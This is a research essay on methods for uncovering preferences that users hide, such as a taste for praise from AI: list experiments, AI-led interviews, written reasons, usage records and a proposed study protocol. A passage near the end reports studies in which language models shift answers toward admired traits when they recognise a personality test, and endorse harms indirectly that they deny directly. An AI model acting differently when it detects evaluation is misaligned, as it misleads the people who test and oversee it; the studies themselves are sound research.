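Developers need to know a disposition exists before they can decide whether to satisfy it, guard against it or ignore it. No single method will find everything that surveys miss, because a method that corrects one kind of gap may do nothing for another.

| Why the disposition is missing | Possible repair | What the repair costs |
|---|---|---|
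| People deny it to others | List experiments, and perhaps interviews by a machine | Thousands of respondents, and no answer for any one person |
| People deny it to themselves | Repeated blind choices, usage records | Privacy, and doubt about what a choice means |
| People have no settled attitude | Repeated questions, an "it depends" option | A second session, and fewer usable answers |
| Nobody asked | Follow-up questions, suggestions from models, letting participants rate each other's criteria | Time, and the risk of planting an opinion |
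| Someone removed it | Written reasons kept beside choices, participants' approval of the final text | Longer documents and slower decisions |

### List experiments at the size of real datasets

List experiments work badly when many items each get only a few judgements, which is how AI companies often collect data. Hitzig and colleagues report that about 17 people took part for the average CoVal prompt. If half of all people have a sensitive trait, and the control items vary as much as in the past experiments that Blair and colleagues averaged, the standard error of a list estimate from N people is √(3.35/(N − 1)).

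| Respondents | Where that number occurs | Standard error, direct question | Standard error, list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | An average CoVal prompt | 12.5 points | 45.8 points |
| 1,002 | Anthropic's public constitution | 1.6 points | 5.8 points |
| 1,500 | The PRISM survey | 1.3 points | 4.7 points |

In a list experiment with 17 people, the 95% margin of error is about 90 points either way, so an estimate of 50% would be consistent with everybody or nobody having the trait. Putting a list to 1,002 people for each of CoVal's 986 prompts would take almost a million responses. It makes more sense to run a few large experiments on general dispositions, such as love of praise, that could affect answers to many prompts. A margin of five points requires about 5,150 people, or about 2,600 with a double list.

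Even a precise estimate of a group's rate can't correct one person's answers. Suppose 60 of 100 raters like praise, but 20 of those 60 deny it, so 40 say yes and 60 say no. Aronow and colleagues' method, which estimates how common the trait is among people who say no, would show that about a third of the noes are false, but not which ones. If the developer changed 20 noes to yes at random, about seven changes would be right and 13 wrong. The total would be correct, but about 27 people would have a false label instead of 20. Rankings are even harder to correct, because they don't show whether a rater chose a response because it was flattering.

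The rate is more useful for checking claims about the whole group. Suppose the developer wrote a rule against praise because only 40% of raters said they liked it. A list estimate of 60%, with a margin of five points, would suggest that most raters like it. Blair and colleagues mention that researchers could recalibrate their estimates if they know the direction and likely size of a bias. Because the bias varies so much between studies, a developer would need a list experiment on the same subject with similar people to do this.

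### Interviews led by AI

An interviewer has to follow up on unexpected answers to find a disposition that no questionnaire covers, and this used to require a trained person for every conversation. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) proposed giving the job to a language model. In their method, GATE, a model asks people open questions or shows them borderline cases it has invented, then uses the replies to predict what they would want. They tested it on content recommendations, moral judgements and rules for valid email addresses. The replies were often more informative than instructions people wrote unaided, and people said the questions raised considerations they had not anticipated.

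Companies now do this on a much larger scale. *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a test in which the company's model Claude interviewed 1,250 professionals for 10 to 15 minutes each. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* covers a second round, which was open to every Claude user in December 2025 and drew 80,508 people from 159 countries. Many first said they wanted to be more productive. When the interviewer asked what this would make possible, other priorities came up, such as cooking with a mother or reading more books.

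In the interviews, people also expressed wishes they might hesitate to tell a stranger. About 14% of participants mainly wanted AI to help them change or feel better as a person, and 5% of that group, or roughly 550 people, wanted a romantic connection with AI. At that rate, a survey of 1,000 people would include about seven.

But Anthropic's way of summarising the interviews could miss that some people like praise. Claude assigned each person's hopes to a single main category, so a man who wanted help with his novel and some encouragement would probably count only under creative expression. Worries could go into several categories, which made a dislike of flattery easier to record than a liking for it, and 10.8% of people worried that AI is too agreeable. Everyone interviewed already used Claude and had chosen to talk to it about AI, so the large sample doesn't make the percentages representative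 of the public.

*Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) compared human and machine interviewers by randomly assigning 41 students to a text interview with a person or with a small language model. The students discussed times when they had needed help with their studies, including times when they had not asked for it. The model asked 31 questions on average and the human interviewers 14, and the model obtained 65% more text. The answers were about equally specific (3.6 and 3.8 on a five-point scale), though the sample was too small to rule out an advantage for humans of up to three-quarters of a point. The human interviewers were not experts, and the researchers had to discard four interviews from the first day because the model repeated itself or produced long irrelevant passages.

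Five of the 20 students interviewed by an AI skipped questions, while none of the 21 interviewed by a human did. Guven and colleagues suggest that refusing a machine may feel less rude, or that the students may have been tired of its follow-ups. If refusing did feel less rude, AI interviewers could help in eliciting people's values, because a skipped question does less harm than an opinion someone makes up to be polite.

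Follow-up questions can also change the opinions they are meant to record. *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (IDEA at The Ohio State University, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,243 Americans on immigration and tariffs. People interviewed by a chatbot gave, on average, 0.75 more reasons for their views on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs, though the survey took a median of 14 minutes instead of six. Their views also became slightly more polarised, so a developer should ask for a rating before and after the interview and keep both.

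### Do people tell a machine more?

People seem to feel less judged by a machine, but this doesn't show that they tell it more of the truth. Vereckey's *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing* describes three experiments by Eric So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang. In one, 965 people imagined having a problem such as credit card debt. Most preferred to explain it to a human, unless the cause was embarrassing, such as frivolous spending. In another, people described an embarrassing problem of their own, and 33% of those writing to a human tried to justify themselves, compared with 15% of those writing to an AI. Making fewer excuses may go with greater candour, but it is not the same thing. Someone who wants advice also has a reason to be honest that a survey respondent lacks.

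The smaller studies have mixed results. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), five of 15 people said they felt more comfortable or more willing to share with a bot, but some gave shallower answers because nobody was listening. Most respondents in *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) were at least as comfortable discussing subjects such as crime and personal finances with an AI interviewer as with a human. In a study of 22 people reported by PsyPost, however, participants disclosed more to a chatbot when they believed it was human.

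Social reference theory suggests why the results might differ. People answering a machine have no interviewer to impress, but they may still want to impress the company that stores the transcript, or themselves. Researchers could test this properly by assigning people with known voting records to a human or machine interviewer and checking their answers against the records.

Greater candour also has a downside for the person being interviewed. *Disclose with Care* (2026) found that people overshared with an interview chatbot on a sensitive topic. In this study of 188 people, letting participants revise their transcripts afterwards with an AI's help reduced the personal information they gave away while maintaining data quality. Developers could copy this, but they should record how many people removed something, since people may delete the embarrassing wishes the developers were looking for.

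### Reasons beside choices

Anyone who sees only that a rater preferred one answer has to guess why. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who types "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and two answers that politely ask what this means. The rater preferred the longer answer because the shorter one seemed a little snarky, but a model given only the preference might infer that people like detail.

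Bell and colleagues' method, Grounded Constitutional AI, uses reasons like this one from HelpSteer2, a dataset of comparisons between answers. It combines them with the general instructions for AI that people wrote for PRISM. The method has five steps:

1. A language model rewrites each reason or instruction as one or more general principles.
2. Software converts the principles into lists of numbers, so that those with similar meanings lie close together, and groups the neighbours. For the PRISM statements, the grouping aims to represent different sets of participants in proportion to their size.
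3. A model summarises the five principles nearest the centre of each group.
4. The summaries receive scores. For a principle drawn from raters' reasons, a model applies it to the original comparisons. Its score is the number of times it picks the rater's choice, divided by the number of comparisons to which it is relevant plus nine. A principle from PRISM scores better if the statements in its group are more alike.
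5. The five best principles from each source form the constitution.

Fifty-one people compared the result with a constitution that a model had inferred from the HelpSteer2 choices without the reasons, and 41 preferred the new one for themselves. This doesn't show that the reasons helped, because the new constitution also drew on PRISM. All 70 comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness came from people who preferred the new constitution, and these themes were much more common in PRISM. When another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, the only significant difference was on fairness, where the older method did better.

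The evidence is better for asking people about both particular answers and AI in general. In a keyword count, 25.5% of the PRISM statements mentioned tone and 11.5% mentioned fairness, compared with 3.6% and 0.7% of the HelpSteer2 reasons. Directness was more common in the reasons (14.2%) than in the statements (8.3%). Bell and colleagues argue that raters seldom mention what models already do well, so a dataset of comparisons will miss wants that are already satisfied. Different people wrote the statements and the reasons, which could also account for some of the difference.

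The scoring tends to filter out principles that rarely apply. A principle that is relevant to ten comparisons and right about all of them scores 10/19, or 53%, while one that is relevant to 1,000 and right about 600 scores 59%. A wish that matters intensely to bereaved people could therefore score lower than a mild general preference for short paragraphs. The score for PRISM principles has a different weakness, because it is higher for statements that resemble each other, and similar wording doesn't show that other people agree.

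Written reasons can also be wrong, as when people in the choice blindness experiments defended answers they had not chosen. Bell and colleagues accept that their constitutions are only candidates, which the people concerned should discuss and ratify. Ratification would give participants a chance to notice if something they said is missing. It would work best if each person could see what happened to their own statement, since few will remember the exact wording weeks later.

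### Letting participants rate each other's criteria

CoVal participants wrote and rated their own criteria, but no one else rated them. A simple fix would be to have other participants rate them too. CoVal has an average of 15.4 criteria per prompt, and if six of those were always ready-made, participants wrote about 9,300. Collecting 20 more ratings for each would take 186,000 ratings, or 186 from each of 1,000 people. At ten seconds per rating, each person would need about half an hour.

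Twenty ratings would give a margin of error of about 22 points on the share who agree. That is enough to distinguish a nearly universal wish from one that few people share, but not 40% support from 60%. Later participants could rate what earlier ones had written, and a second session would cover the rest. In CoVal, 685 of the original participants did return for a follow-up study.

People may agree with a criterion simply because it sounds sensible. To detect this, organisers could show a random half of the raters the opposite statement, for example "Start with what is wrong" instead of "Start with what is good". They could also include a few criteria unrelated to the prompt and see how many people endorse them. They should hide authors' names and earlier scores from raters. They should also publish the low-scoring criteria, because deleting them would again lose minority wishes.

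Polis and New York's survey on a greener city already asked people to respond to ideas that other participants had written, but nobody has tried this on CoVal. It would probably help most with wishes that people recognise as soon as they see them. A man who is embarrassed to write that he likes praise may find it easier to agree with someone else's statement, but he may still deny it.

### What usage records add

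Records of real conversations might reveal dispositions that people don't admit to themselves, because they show what people ask for when nobody is surveying them. Anthropic (2026) let three outside groups study about 250,000 conversations with Claude. Researchers wrote questions, Claude answered each question for every conversation, and the researchers saw only categories and percentages.

Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab found that people handed over consequential tasks in more than half of the conversations, although earlier research had suggested that they mostly kept such work for themselves. Early results from a group at the University of Oxford bear more directly on flattery. People were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm, and pushed back in those where it refused or disagreed. This is consistent with people preferring agreement, but cheerful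 users may also make a model warmer, and people have good reason to object when a model is wrong.

Records can also contradict what people say about themselves, but such comparisons need care. In Anthropic's interviews with professionals, 65% said AI mainly helped them with tasks and 35% said it mainly did the tasks for them. In Claude's usage records, the split was 47% to 49%. Besides inaccurate self-reports, Anthropic suggests several explanations, including differences between the two groups and editing that people do after the chat ends. The interview figures are also percentages of people, while the usage figures are percentages of tasks. If nine people each collaborate with AI on one task and a tenth person hands over nine tasks, 90% of the people collaborate but only half of the tasks are collaborative.

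Researchers can easily misinterpret conversations they aren't allowed to read. Anthropic found that poorly worded questions could put conversations into misleading categories, and that these errors were hard to catch without reading the conversations. The outside groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's data, and some questions that worked on WildChat failed on Claude's.

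Consent is a more serious difficulty, because accepting a chatbot's terms of service is very different from agreeing that a company may infer what you won't admit. Asking permission for each study would be fairer, but people with something to hide would probably refuse more often. Chat records also leave out people who don't use the product and wishes that users express elsewhere. If the novelist goes to his sister for praise, his chats with an AI system may contain only requests for criticism.

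### Asking models what to ask

Language models can easily suggest questions that surveys miss. They have learned from novels, diaries and confessions as well as survey reports, and can propose hundreds of things that people might want from an AI system. But they may avoid the embarrassing ones. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha et al., 2024) reports that when models could tell they were taking a personality test, their answers shifted towards traits that people admire. GPT-4's answers moved by about 1.2 standard deviations of human scores.

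This doesn't prove that models write timid questions, so developers should test whether they do. They could collect 100 questions from models and 100 from people, put them all to respondents in private, and count how many in each set reveal a common wish that existing surveys missed. It might help to ask a model what a satirist would say people want from AI, instead of asking it to draft a questionnaire.

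Letting models answer the questions on people's behalf is riskier, because their answers depend heavily on the format. In *Hidden Topics*, Chupilkin (2026) ran list experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5, all since overtaken by newer models. The sensitive statements said that torture, discrimination, mass surveillance or a first nuclear strike "can sometimes be justified". All three models reported agreeing with more statements when the list included the one about surveillance. Claude and Gemini also did so for the other three subjects, although neither endorsed any of those three when asked directly. Adding the false statement that the Sun rises in the West made no difference, so the longer list probably didn't cause the increases.

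Chupilkin's lists did not hide a model's answer on the sensitive item. The control items were two obvious truths and two obvious falsehoods, such as that dolphins are mammals and that the Earth is flat. A competent model will count two of them, so an answer of "three" openly endorses the sensitive item. Chupilkin interprets the gaps as approval that direct questions had masked. More likely, training discourages models from saying yes to torture but has less effect when they are asked for a number. Chupilkin himself cautions against treating the results as fundamental beliefs.

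Models' stated values are also a poor guide to their choices under some conditions. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values in the abstract with the rankings implied by their choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When a large version of Llama 3.1 had to choose between two values every time, the correlation between its two rankings was about 0.2. When it could also answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, the correlation rose to about 0.7, since only its firmer preferences remained. But when models could give those answers in the dilemmas too, many did so most of the time, and the correlation fell to around zero or below.

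A developer who used models as stand-ins for people could get very different values by changing the answer options. The same experiment would be worth running on human raters. If many of them choose "depends" when it is offered, a dataset of forced choices will exaggerate how firm their preferences are.

### A proposed protocol for love of praise

Nobody has tested the following proposed protocol as a whole. It is meant to estimate how many people like praise from an AI system, how many hide this, and what they want done about it.

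1. **Find the question.** Researchers interview 100 people about the last AI answer that pleased them and the last that annoyed them, with follow-ups. They also ask several models and a few critics of the project what the interviews missed. A suggestion goes forward even if only one source makes it. Whether models and critics would improve the list is untested.

2. **Write one exact statement.** An example is "I would rather get feedback that praises my work than equally useful feedback that doesn't." This keeps a taste for praise separate from a dislike of criticism. A pilot group explains in its own words what the statement means, and the researchers revise it if people disagree.

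3. **Compare secret and open answers.** In a double list experiment, 3,000 people see the statement on one of two lists. The control version includes a false but plausible statement, as Ostwald and Riambau recommend. The same people then answer the question directly, with "it depends" as an option. The list estimate would have a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about seven points. Researchers have used both methods many times, but not on praise from AI.

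4. **Observe blind choices.** Another 300 people submit 20 short passages of their own writing. For each passage, they choose twice between two answers that contain the same criticisms, one of which adds praise. Independent editors make sure that the praise is deserved in one comparison and undeserved in the other. Participants complete half of the comparisons two weeks after the rest, with the answers in random order. Such comparisons are common, but separating earned praise from unearned praise in this way is untested.

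5. **Show people their own results.** Each participant sees how often he chose praise and says whether he expected this and what he would want an AI system to do. This could separate people who had simply never noticed the taste from those who explain it away. It could also embarrass people into disowning a harmless preference, and nobody has tested which effect is stronger.

6. **Let others rate the resulting criteria.** Participants write down what they want, for example "Praise me only when I've earned it", and 20 other people rate each criterion. The organisers publish all the ratings and ask participants to approve the summary. This step is untested for embarrassing wishes.

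The fourth step needs a rule for calling someone's choices consistent. Someone who chose by tossing a coin would pick praise at least 15 times out of 20 only about 2% of the time, so 15 is a reasonable threshold. But someone who favours praise three times out of four would reach it only about 62% of the time, so the result would understate how many people moderately prefer praise. This step also takes the most work, since the participants would make 12,000 comparisons and the editors would read 6,000 passages.

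Telling participants at the start that the study is about praise would influence their choices. Researchers could instead tell them that it may reveal preferences they don't expect, explain the subject afterwards, and let anyone withdraw or edit their comments. The dataset doesn't need to include names, and the company that trains the model doesn't need to see individual results.

The final step is to write a record that keeps the different measures apart. The results below are invented.

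| Measure | Result | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Agree with the statement when asked directly | 40% | 2 points |
| Agree according to the double list | 58% | 5 points |
| Regularly choose earned praise | 52% | 6 points |
| Regularly choose unearned praise | 15% | 4 points |
| Want AI to offer earned praise, among those who regularly choose it | 70% | 7 points |

In this example, the 18-point gap between the first two figures suggests that many people hide the taste from others. If far more people had chosen praise than admitted to the taste even on the list, self-deception or a failure to notice would be more plausible. With the figures for unearned praise and for what people want, a developer would know not to treat the whole 58% as a request for flattery.

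The margins of error cover only chance, so the record should also give the number of people who answered "it depends", the number who changed their choices between sessions, and how the list estimate would change if 5% or 10% of respondents had answered at random. It should identify who could not take part, such as people who never write anything they would show to a stranger, and include a date for repeating the study, because people may want something different after living with AI systems that praise them.
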